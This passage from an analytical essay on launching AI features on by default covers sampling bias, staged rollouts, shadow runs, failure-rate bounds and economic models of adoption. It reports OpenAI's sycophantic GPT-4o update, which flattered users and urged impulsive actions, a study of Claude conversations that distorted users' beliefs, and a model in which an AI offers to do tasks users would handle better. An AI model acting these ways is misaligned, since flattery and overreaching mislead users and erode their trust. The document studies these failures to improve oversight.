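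Asking people to opt in can also bias a sample toward either sicker or healthier people. *REPRESENT* covers more than 40,000 patients admitted to hospital in Switzerland in one year, 64% of whom had not given consent. Those who had were older and better off, and had more illnesses, especially cancer and chronic heart disease. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a trial that randomly assigned people to opt-in or opt-out invitations for a study of angina, a type of chest pain. The response was 38% under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, and the opt-in group was healthier.

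Volunteers for an AI feature could also run into more or fewer failures than typical users. Experts may run into fewer because they know what the tool does badly, or more because they give it harder work. A developer who assumes that volunteers are always too positive could adjust the figures in the wrong direction.

Asking people whether they would share data doesn't show how many will. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% said they were willing to donate their data. Only about a third of those willing users, or roughly 27% of the whole group, donated it.

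### Why two million volunteers can be worse than 10,000 people chosen at random

Suppose that 100 million people use a feature that is on by default, and that 2 million of them volunteer to share their data. Each person uses the feature once. It fails for 1% of the volunteers and for 3% of the other 98 million, perhaps because the volunteers write mostly in English. The true failure rate is

(2 million × 1% + 98 million × 3%) / 100 million = 2.96%.

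The volunteers' data give a failure rate of 1%, with a 95% margin of error of only 0.014 percentage points, but this estimate is wrong by a factor of three. A dashboard would show 20,000 failures among 2 million people, while nearly 3 million people overall had experienced one.

Now suppose the developer checks the feature for 10,000 users chosen at random. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.0296 × 0.9704 / 10,000) = 0.33 percentage points,

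so the estimate will usually fall between about 2.6% and 3.3%. This sample is one two-hundredth the size of the other and much closer to the truth. In terms of typical error, the 2 million volunteers are worth about as much as a random sample of 75 people.

More volunteers of the same kind don't help, because a larger sample reduces only random error. Suppose that 8 million of the remaining users resemble the volunteers and have the same 1% failure rate. If a recruitment campaign persuades all of them to share their data, the margin of error falls to 0.006 points, but the estimate stays at 1%, which is 1.96 points too low. Recruiting different people would help. If the 8 million recruits were typical of the other 98 million users, the combined estimate would rise to 2.6%. Even then, a random sample of 10,000 users could give a more accurate estimate.

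Weighting can correct part of the bias. If the developer knows that failures depend on language and what share of all users write in each language, it can count each volunteer who writes in Polish more heavily. This works only for characteristics the developer has recorded, and only if the Polish speakers who volunteer resemble those who don't. It can't produce information about a group with no volunteers, such as the Windows users missing from Go's first sample.

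A sample biased in this way can still reveal a fault early. At a rate of 1%, the volunteers would expose it almost at once, long before enough people had complained to meet the threshold in the earlier model of reporting. But the developer may then assume the fault is only a third as common as it is and give it a low priority.

### When users like the failure

A representative sample of ratings can also mislead if users enjoy a model's faulty behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too readily. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

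OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) described how this happened. The model is trained to give answers that score highly on several reward signals, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no result for the same update without the ratings signal, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

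Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. The small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. With only those impressions against the update, OpenAI released it, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call."

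The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new personality was the default for ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

A larger A/B test would probably have measured the same approval more precisely. The expert testers were few and did not represent the users, but their job was to judge the model's behavior, while users were rating answers that agreed with them.

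Ratings of a different chatbot show the same tendency. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to search more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. People seem to have rated Claude lower when they recognised the harm.

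The researchers could not compare these ratings with the same person's rating of a better answer, so they can't establish that users preferred the harmful version. The raters had also chosen to give feedback. Still, both cases suggest that developers should not use approval to measure failures that users may not recognise.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as hallucination or personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its release tests, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and announce even subtle updates. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily as well.

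Another proposal was an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models before release and comment on them directly. This could produce detailed criticism like the expert testers'. But the participants would be volunteers, so their feedback would have the biases already described.

### Learning without collecting everything by default

Alternatively, software can analyse conversations so that employees don't have to read them. Sharma and colleagues also studied 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations using a tool called Clio. A model rated each conversation for signs of the problems they were studying. The system then grouped descriptions of similar behaviour in the flagged conversations and summarised each group, and the researchers worked from the summaries. The method included people who never rate anything, and it could find rare problems. Severe potential to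 distort a user's view of reality appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than ten cases.

The critics of Go's telemetry could make the same objection they made to Cox here. The company is still processing people's conversations, even if no employee reads them, and promising to limit who sees the results is not the same as asking users for permission. The objection is stronger for private conversations than for weekly counts of how often a compiler ran.

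Sharma and colleagues also found that the summaries did not always match the conversations. In some conversations flagged because the user treated Claude as their master, the user was the master instead. The tool examined each conversation separately, so it could not detect regret that a user expressed a week later or only to a friend. Message summaries might be easier to check, because a reviewing model can compare each one with its thread, but that model could still miss the same errors as the one that wrote the summary.

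The other option is to ask a random sample of users. The Go team did this for its survey by showing prompts in some code editors, which left out people who use other editors. Open invitations can also bring in unusable responses. According to the Go team's report on its 2025 survey (2026), the team combined random prompts with public invitations and received 7,070 responses, of which it kept 5,379 after removing bots and other very low-quality answers.

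A survey records only what people noticed, so finding errors that read fluently requires a panel whose members let reviewers read their threads and summaries. If checking one summary takes two minutes, checking 10,000 takes about 333 hours, or roughly $6,700 at $20 an hour, before any payment to the panel. If those summaries come from 500 people who supply 20 each, the result will be less precise than the earlier margin suggests, because one person's failures tend to have the same cause.

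Paying people makes them more likely to join the panel, but it also attracts those who most want the money. As in a test with planted errors, panel members may also be more careful than ordinary users. Email threads also contain messages from people who never joined the panel. Reviewers could limit the intrusion by using software to remove names and deleting the threads after checking them, but those people would still not have agreed to the review.

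People chosen at random can also refuse, so those who accept may not represent all users. If the developer invites 10,000 of the same 100 million users at random, about 200 will resemble the volunteers. Suppose all 200 accept. If 20% of the other 9,800 also accept, and are typical of that group, the estimated failure rate is 2.8%, close to the true 2.96%. If only 2% of them accept, the estimate drops to 2.0%. With a random invitation, unlike an open call for volunteers, the developer knows how many people declined, and spending money on a second request to them may improve the estimate more than inviting another 10,000.

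## Rolling out in stages and testing the default itself

Even a well-chosen sample reveals a failure only after someone has run into it. A developer can release a feature to a small group first to limit how many people encounter the failure. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update without taking this step.

### An update that reached every machine at once

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows customers a routine update describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for, and machines that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (2024).

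CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which listed 21 inputs for this type of rule, and the software, which supplied only 20. The program that checked new rules was also built for 21 inputs, so it passed the faulty rule. Earlier rules had a wildcard (an entry that matches anything) in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules needed that value, so the software tried to read past the end of its list.

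CrowdStrike says it trusted the new rules partly because it had released four of the same type in March and April without trouble. Those releases were weak evidence, because none of them used the 21st input.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Its detection rules skipped those stages because they were data rather than code. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress that the company sent out 10 to 12 rule updates a day and that this one went "to all customers in one session", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

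AI products have a similar gap, since a developer can change a model's standing instructions without releasing new software. One such change, the instruction to write shorter answers, made Claude Code worse in April 2026. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its guide for reliability engineers, says that new programs and new configurations trigger most of the company's incidents. Staged rollouts should therefore cover both.

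Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Meyers testified that technicians at first restored them by hand and that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024).

CrowdStrike now sends its detection rules to successively larger groups, or "rings", and collects data from each before moving to the next. It also corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the software reading past the end of the input list. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the software could detect repeated crashes and put a machine into a safe mode, and customers could keep their machines on a chosen version of the rules. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) reports that security vendors in its partner programme must now release updates gradually and monitor the results.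 These accounts give no example of a faulty update that the rings have stopped.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to a random 1% of machines and taken the same 78 minutes to react, it would have crashed about 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million. Crashes are much easier to catch in a staged rollout than errors in fluent AI output.

### The tools for a gradual release

A *feature flag* is a setting, usually on the developer's servers, that determines which accounts get a feature. An email service can install the code for summaries everywhere but turn it on for only 1% of accounts, then 10%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a staged rollout even for a change in a model's instructions. The developer first tests the change offline, then applies it to 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, and reverses it if quality or satisfaction falls. Two days is long enough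 to catch common faults that show up quickly, but not a misfiled bill that results in a late fee a month later.

In *shadow running*, the AI works on real input but users don't see its output. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) describes a week-long shadow run on the games platform Roblox, in which a new model handled live searches quickly and without failed requests. Roblox then used one part of the model's output for 10% of traffic for four days, with another 10% as a comparison. Game plays that began with a search rose by 0.34% per user. The shadow run could not have measured this change, because users didn't see the model's output.

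A shadow run can also reveal that a model doesn't work at all. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. In development it scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the hospital its score fell to 0.50, because it classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the score to about 0.85. The error harmed no patients, because their doctors never saw the predictions.

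Kwong and colleagues found the problem because they compared predictions with what later happened to patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 such trials and found that far fewer reported this kind of check than technical scores. Without it, a shadow run of message summaries would reveal delays and crashes but miss errors in summaries that read well. Reviewers need to compare a sample of the summaries with the original threads, which raises the privacy problems described earlier.

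Shadow running can't measure vigilance, because users see no AI output to check. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation that hid the AI's findings from radiologists. This removed the risk that they would rely on the AI too much, but it also meant the evaluation couldn't test whether they would do so if they saw its findings.

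Safeguards can run in shadow mode too. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system that controls a company's use of AI models. Administrators can see how close people are to a new limit before the system starts blocking anyone. A developer could test automatic review of an agent's actions in the same way, counting the actions it would wrongly block before it can interrupt anyone's work. A shadow run of the agent itself has to record proposed actions without carrying them out, or it may send the same email twice.

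The new version then goes to a small first group, which Google calls the *canary*. Everyone else is the *control*. In Google's example, a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which may look like ordinary variation, but the fault is obvious if the developer measures the canary separately. Google advises against comparing the service before and after a change, since people may use it differently at different times, such as weekends. It also suggests starting with the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and adding less certain measures as the group grows.

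A *hold-out group* does not get the feature when everyone else does. Suppose complaints about an email service rise by 10% in the month after summaries launch. If they rise just as much in the hold-out group, the summaries are probably not the cause. This comparison is most useful for slow, diffuse harm. The group has to be large enough to produce a measurable number of complaints.

The last tool is a *remote off switch*, which can be the same feature flag set to zero. With such a switch, Apple could have stopped its news summaries without making ordinary users wait for a software update. *Canary Release* notes that developers have less control over software installed on people's own devices, so they need to build in the switch before release.

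The switch also needs a rule for when a device can't receive the instruction. The company system described above keeps its last working settings if new ones fail to load. That is sensible for most settings, but with an off switch it would leave the faulty feature running. The same system shows administrators their saved settings separately from those in force. A developer turning off an AI feature needs that information too, along with a count of the devices that have not yet responded. Failures that have already happened may still need repair after new ones stop, as CrowdStrike found.

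### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the first group uses a feature for a week and nobody finds a failure. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on how often it could still be failing. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a feature has been used n times without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons that this approximation works well for n above 30. They applied it to published reports of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the report, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

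To rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000, a developer needs 300,000 uses without a failure, and someone has to check every one. At two minutes per check and $20 an hour, that would cost $200,000. Relying on user reports is cheaper but requires many more uses. If users notice and report only 5% of failures, the developer needs 300,000 / 0.05 = 6 million uses without a report. At 1%, it needs 30 million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

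The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300,000 uses without a failure, the true rate might be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance nevertheless prefers this rule to counts of spontaneous reports for classifying how common a side effect is, if the side effect appeared only after the drug went on sale. The paper warns that this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

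The rule also assumes that the uses are independent and resemble those to come. The second assumption did not hold for CrowdStrike's four earlier rules, and it may not hold for an AI feature tested mainly in English. If 1% of the 6 million summaries were in Polish, and Polish speakers also reported 5% of failures, those 60,000 summaries would count as only 3,000 checked uses. The failure rate in Polish could be as high as one in 1,000.

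### Setting stage sizes and stopping rules

The rule of three can show how much larger than the last each stage can safely be. In the earlier example of an email service with 100 million users, people read 952 million summaries a month under default-on, or about 222 million a week. Suppose that reviewers check 10,000 summaries from a shadow run and find no serious errors. Suppose also that users report 5% of serious errors, and that the developer then releases the feature in week-long stages and receives no reports.

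| Stage | Summaries read | Serious errors there could be | Upper limit on the error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | None | None | 300 per million |
| 0.1% of users | 222,000 | 67 | 142 per million |
| 1% of users | 2.2 million | 316 | 23 per million |
| 10% of users | 22 million | 504 | 2.4 per million |
| Everyone, first week | 222 million | 536 | Depends on the reports |

The third column multiplies the summaries in each stage by the limit from the stages before it. Although each stage is ten times larger than the last, the possible damage barely grows after the 1% stage, because the limit on the error rate falls almost as fast. If the previous stage had n uses and the reporting rate is r, the limit is 3/(r × n). A stage g times as large could therefore contain up to

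3 × g / r

errors, or 600 with the figures above. This is slightly higher than the totals in the table, which also count the evidence from earlier stages.

Developers should therefore release a feature more slowly when people check it less closely. A developer who can accept at most 600 serious errors in a stage can expand the rollout tenfold each time if users report 5% of those errors, but only twofold if they report 1%. Going from 0.1% of users to everyone would take three increases in the first case and ten in the second.

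Staging is much less effective against rare faults. In the earlier model of a default-on feature, one use in a million failed and people reported 1% of failures. With 1% of users in the first stage, the fifth report would arrive after an average of 556 days. A week-long stage would almost certainly miss the fault, and the developer would discover it only after the full launch. The developer still needs planted errors and reviewed samples to estimate the reporting rate, and the off switch has to work after the rollout ends.

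Stopping at the first report is reasonable while the group is small, but too strict later. If the developer accepts one serious error per million summaries, a feature with that error rate would produce about 22 errors and 1.1 reports in the 10% stage. Stopping at the first report would halt this acceptable feature about two times in three. Stopping at the fourth would halt it only about 3% of the time, and would still catch a feature with ten times that error rate more than 99% of the time. If the stage ended with three reports, though, the upper limit would be about 7.8/n instead of 3/n, so the next stage should be smaller.

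*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what would stop the rollout of a feature that influences what users do. Once a launch is under way, a team with a deadline can easily explain away reports of problems.

The team can check a running total of reports as often as it likes, because checking doesn't change whether the total reaches four by the end of the week. Repeatedly comparing averages between the canary and the control is riskier. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the team runs it once. Running it ten times as the data accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix developers did repeat such tests to try to catch faults early,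 and describes *sequential* tests, which keep the false-alarm rate fixed however often the team looks.

Averages can also hide serious failures. Lindon and colleagues point out that the average delay before a video starts can stay the same while very long delays become more common, so their tests compare the whole distribution of delays. Similarly, an AI feature's average rating could stay the same while its worst answers become more harmful.

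*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses the size of each rollout stage. The developer sets a budget for total harm and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. After each stage, the algorithm compares users who received the change with those who did not, estimates how much of the budget remains, and calculates the largest next group that keeps the risk within the accepted level. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of exceeding the budget across four stages, each stage can have a chance of about 1.3%. The method aims to reach half of all users quickly, since an even split gives the most precise comparison. But it counts only the harm that its measurements capture, so errors that nobody notices would not reduce the budget, and the rollout would speed up.

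### Choosing the first group

An opt-in trial is a poor guide to how a default-on launch will go. Volunteers differ from other users, as the Go surveys showed. They know that the feature is on, and they may expect a trial version to make mistakes. Because they turned it on themselves, they have less reason to see the setting as the company's recommendation.

These differences can lead a developer to make the stages too large. In the earlier email example, the reporting rate fell from 5% under default-off to about 2% under default-on. A developer who relied on the 5% from an opt-in trial would expect 111,000 checked uses from the 1% stage but get only about 43,000. Anthropic's early data on automatic review in Claude Code also came from people who had opted in.

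To predict how a default-on launch will go, the developer should choose the first group at random and give it exactly what everyone else will get, including the starting setting, notice and off switch. It should randomise by account rather than by visit, or the feature will appear and disappear for the same person. Where an administrator controls the setting, it should randomise by organisation. If the law requires people to opt in, the developer can neither test nor launch a default-on version.

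CrowdStrike now lets customers choose whether to be among the first to receive its detection updates, according to The Record. A hospital can therefore wait while other customers find out whether an update causes crashes. But customers may volunteer spare machines, so an early stage with no reported problems is weaker evidence that the update is safe for the machines that matter most. A developer can use volunteers to find obvious faults and then a random group to measure how common the remaining faults are.

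### Randomising the default

A staged rollout compares people who are offered a feature with a hold-out group who are not. To test the default, two groups need access to the feature, with the setting starting on for one and off for the other. The hold-out group can't serve as the default-off group because its members can't turn the feature on.

Vigilance is hard to compare in this experiment because most people in the default-off group will never see a summary. The developer could recruit people who agree to later testing, assign their defaults at random, and wait a month. Everyone would then read the same threads and summaries, some with planted errors, whatever their setting. The developer should ask for consent before assigning the defaults, because the default could otherwise affect who agrees to take part.

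Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Starts on | Starts off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the feature on | 90% | 5% | 85 points |
| Planted errors caught | 22% | 30% | −8 points |

Turning the feature on by default reduced the share of errors caught by 8 percentage points. Self-selection can't explain this difference, because the comparison includes everyone in each group, even people who changed the setting. This is also the most relevant figure for the launch, when some people will change the setting too.

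Comparing people by the setting they ended up with would reintroduce selection bias, because people who turn the feature off may differ from those who keep it on. If the 90% who kept the feature on caught 20% of errors and the 10% who turned it off caught 40%, the average across everyone would still be 22%, but the two groups would differ by 20 percentage points.

The developer may also want to know how much having the feature on changes a person's attention. The default changed the setting for only 85% of people, since 5% would have had the feature on anyway and 10% would have had it off. If the whole effect came from those 85%, it was

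−8 / 0.85 = −9.4 points

per person moved. Li and colleagues' method for sizing stages doesn't make this adjustment, because it assumes that everyone keeps the version they are assigned.

The −9.4 is correct only if the default affects attention solely by switching the feature on. It also requires that nobody does the opposite of the default, turning the feature off when it starts on and on when it starts off. The first condition is doubtful, because people can read a default as advice. Suppose the 5% who would have the feature on either way also check less when it starts on, because they assume the company vouches for it. If the share of errors they catch falls by 20 points, they account for 5% × 20 = 1 point of the overall 8-point drop. Dividing the other 7 points by 0.85 gives an effect of −8.2 for each person whose setting the default changes. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations,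 but the overall effect of −8 is valid under both.

Detecting an effect this large doesn't require many participants. With 1,000 people in each group and one planted error per person, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to −4 percentage points. Detecting a drop from 30% to 28% with 80% power would require about 8,000 people in each group. If administrators set the default for whole organisations, the developer needs more people because colleagues tend to behave alike.

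One month may also be too short. In the pension studies, the gap between the defaults narrowed over several years as more people signed up on their own. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A developer can keep a small random group on the other default after launch and repeat the planted-error test every few months, using new participants each time so that practice doesn't make people look more vigilant than they are.

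## Choosing between on, off and a required choice

A randomised test can show that turning a feature on by default gives it to many more people and lowers the share of errors they catch, but not whether the wider adoption is worth the missed errors. That depends on what people gain from the feature, who is harmed by its failures and whether anyone can undo them. Economists have modelled several parts of this decision and recommend different settings, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

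### When to ask people

Carroll and colleagues modelled employees whose savings rate starts at a default that may not suit them. An employee with an unsuitable rate is worse off in every period. Changing the rate takes more effort at some times than at others, so it can make sense to wait for a convenient moment, but people who give too much weight to the present wait too long. In this model, requiring a choice works best when employees want very different savings rates and procrastinate badly. A default works better when most want a similar rate, or when they know too little to choose well.

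To apply the model to an AI feature with invented figures, suppose unwanted summaries cause a user 4 cents' worth of annoyance a week, and finding the switch takes effort worth between 50 cents and $1.50, depending on the week. A patient user turns the summaries off after three or four weeks on average, at a total cost of 74 cents in annoyance and effort. A user who counts future costs at half their value takes about 15 weeks, at a cost of $1.09. Making the second user find the switch immediately would cost $1 on average, only 9 cents less.

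A gain that small would not justify putting everyone through the same effort, including people the default already suits. But answering a question during setup usually takes much less effort than finding a switch later. If answering costs 10 cents and all users procrastinate like the second one, asking is better than setting a default when the default would be a poor fit for more than 9% of users. If one answer in five is wrong, and those people then have to find the switch, the threshold rises to 29%. Some users could plausibly answer wrongly, since some people in the search-engine experiment changed their minds after trying Bing.

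The model also allows for a default that is deliberately inconvenient for some people, so that they change it quickly. This is hard to do with an on/off switch but easier with an agent's spending limit. If the limit starts at zero, people who want the agent to shop for them will soon raise it, because the agent can't buy anything until they do.

Carroll and colleagues suggest splitting the decision when people have the expertise for only part of it. Employees could choose how much to save, which they understand fairly well, while the employer sets a default for how to invest it. An email service could similarly ask users whether they want summaries but choose the underlying model itself.

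Some people would like a default-off feature but never get round to switching it on. A one-tap offer is likely to help them more than a notice that the feature exists. To encourage pension saving, some employers sent staff a postcard with a savings rate and investments already filled in, which needed only a signature. Cards and web pages of this kind raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. Prompting people to think about saving had no measurable effect. Of 123 employees who answered a survey about their saving, 3.3% joined the pension plan in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who had not answered.

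### When people learn from each other

Carroll and colleagues treat each person's decision separately. Carlin, Gervais and Manso (2010), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Information Sharing, and Financial Decision-Making*, add the possibility that people learn from one another. In their model, the best choice for each person depends on a common factor and a personal one. A well-meaning planner knows the common factor and can reveal it through a default. Each person can also make an effort to find out exactly what suits them, and succeeds with probability

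own effort + α × average effort of everyone else,

where α measures how much other people's effort helps. A default leaves people with less to find out, so they make less effort, and everyone learns less from everyone else. The table shows the average loss, including the cost of effort, for a case in which the personal factor matters nine times as much as the common one.

| Help from others (α) | Loss with a default | Loss without a default |
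|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.42 | 6.82 |
| 0.9 | 3.85 | 3.64 |

A default works better than no default when people learn mostly alone, and worse when they learn mostly from each other. Having no default can be better only if α is above one half, which is a hard condition to meet. Programmers who warn each other about a coding agent's errors might meet it. Readers of private message summaries probably don't, because each sees different errors and has little reason to discuss them.

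The case against a default is stronger if the model's planner makes mistakes or if people trust the planner too much. Both seem likely with AI features, and a company also has commercial reasons for its choice that the model's planner lacks.

### Learning through use or through time

A larger disagreement is over how quickly to adopt a technology whose harms are still unknown. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that uncertainty about AI can be a reason to adopt it faster, while Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt it gradually. Both papers model whole economies, but a developer choosing a default faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

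| | Gans | Acemoglu and Lensman |
|---|---|---|
| What reveals harm | Use: more adoption makes discovery likelier | Time: discovery is equally likely at any level of adoption |
| Can adopters turn back? | Always in one case, never in the other | Some sectors can and others can't |
| Size of the damage | Fixed for each unit of use | Grows with the technology's abilities |
| Best policy | Fast if people can turn back, otherwise mixed | Slow at first, then faster |

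Suppose, in Gans's model, that using a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it does damage of 4 per period if it turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any chance to learn, a planner should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, and the planner can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of 39%. (Some formulas printed in the January 2024 version don't follow from its payoff equations, so these figures come from the equations.)

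If the planner can't reverse adoption, it should again be cautious. At a 20% probability of harm, it should start at 69% of full use instead of 100%. At 28%, a planner who can learn should start at 42%, while one who can't would not adopt at all.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns nothing from early adoption, so the only drawback of waiting is that the benefits are delayed. In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of occurring and would take 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not then give it up. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because its potential damage also grows faster. The researchers chose these figures to illustrate the model, and they acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn in practice.

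An AI feature that fails silently fits neither model well, because people can use it for months without discovering the harm. We can adjust Gans's model for this by assuming that full use has only some chance of revealing the harm. With a 28% probability of harm and the other figures unchanged, a full launch is then worthwhile only if that chance is above about 30%. It would be well above 30% for a frequent crash, but might be lower for a rare error in a fluent summary.

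Gans's model also assumes that half as much use gives half the chance of discovery, but a service with 100 million users can find a common fault with only 1% of them. The value of learning is therefore a stronger argument for a staged release to randomly chosen users than for turning a feature on for everyone at once. Gans leans towards this view in a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

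### When users can't see where the AI is reliable

So far the models treat a technology as either harmful or safe, but an AI feature can be excellent at one task and wrong on another that looks almost the same. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares such a system to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres between its supports, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is

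20% × 2 + 80% × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Users meet an AI's weak areas more often than a simple average would suggest. Improving the model shrinks all of these areas without changing the ratio between the actual rate and the expected one, so a better model can still surprise people.

The supports represent questions the AI can answer correctly, and its expected error grows with the distance from them. Users who can't see the supports must rely on the AI for everything or for nothing. Gans cites an organisation's policy of using AI by default as an example of such blind adoption. If users can see the supports, they rely on the AI only where it is dependable, and they gain from it even when blind adoption would do more harm than good. When blind adoption just breaks even, users with perfect information get about a third of the value of a flawless tool in the model.

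Real confidence signals are imperfect, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Still, the model supports an option between on and off. For example, an email service could summarize threads only in the languages and lengths for which reviewers have found its summaries reliable. This would also help people who never open the settings.

An agent that judges its own reliability may not solve the problem. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models an AI that can accurately assess its reliability on a task and either offers to continue or stops. Suppose doing the task personally is worth 1 to a user and having the AI do it perfectly is worth 1.5. The user would want to delegate only if the expected loss from errors is below 0.5. The AI's reward depends on the quality of its work but not on what the user could have achieved without it, so it offers to continue whenever the expected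 loss is below 1.5. When the expected loss is between 0.5 and 1.5, the AI therefore offers to do work that the user would be better off keeping. Caro-Burnett suggests giving the AI credit for handing over tasks that a person would do better.

### What companies and users gain

The company usually chooses the default, and a product team that must show growth has a reason to prefer default-on. In the email forecast, default-on raised the number of people with summaries enabled far more than the number actively using them.

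The cases described so far include no documented instance of a company counting people as users of a feature merely because a default setting exposed them to it. The evidence for this practice is circumstantial, such as Notion's easily triggered AI shortcut and TechSpot's guess about Apple's motive. Low opt-out rates, like Firefox's, don't measure use. Readers of a usage figure should check whether it counts accounts with the feature on, people who saw its output or people who did something with that output.

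Companies also bear only part of the harm from failures. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this makes firms adopt a new technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the uses that harm society most don't always harm the adopter. One example in the paper is AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for a social media platform. One remedy in the model is a tax equal to the expected damage that the firm would otherwise ignore. A company could imitate this by charging each product team for the estimated cost of its feature's failures, including harm to other people.

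Users who report a failure spend their own time, but other people get most of the benefit. A 30-second report costs someone who values their time at $20 an hour about 17 cents. In the earlier failure-count model, default-on users reported 1% of failures, so one additional report would let the developer act about 100 failures sooner. If each failure costs $5, that report is worth about $500 to other users. Developers therefore have good reason to make reporting effortless, tell users what their reports changed, and perhaps pay for confirmed faults.

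A company can profit by limiting an AI's autonomy, even when more autonomy would be legal and technically possible. In Caro-Burnett's analysis, a provider sells a range of products and may limit the AI's autonomy in the cheaper ones so that customers who value it most will buy the expensive ones. A cautious setting on a cheap plan is therefore weak evidence that the provider considers more autonomy unsafe.

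The model also predicts that products allowing more autonomy will come with better tools for guiding and supervising it. Caro-Burnett scored 35 AI products and deployments, with ChatGPT's help, and found a correlation of 0.55 between autonomy and the quality of these tools, or 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial products. The sample was hand-picked, so the figures only illustrate the pattern. The practical risk for a buyer is a product that starts with high autonomy but few controls.

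### The case for each setting

The best argument for default-on is that many people would benefit from a feature they will never look for. In the email forecast, default-off leaves 44 million people without summaries they would like. Default-off favours people who are comfortable changing settings, and those who miss out may be the ones who most need the help. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities* (2021) found that designs steering people towards better options helped consumers with lower incomes, less education, less financial knowledge and weaker number skills more than they helped others.

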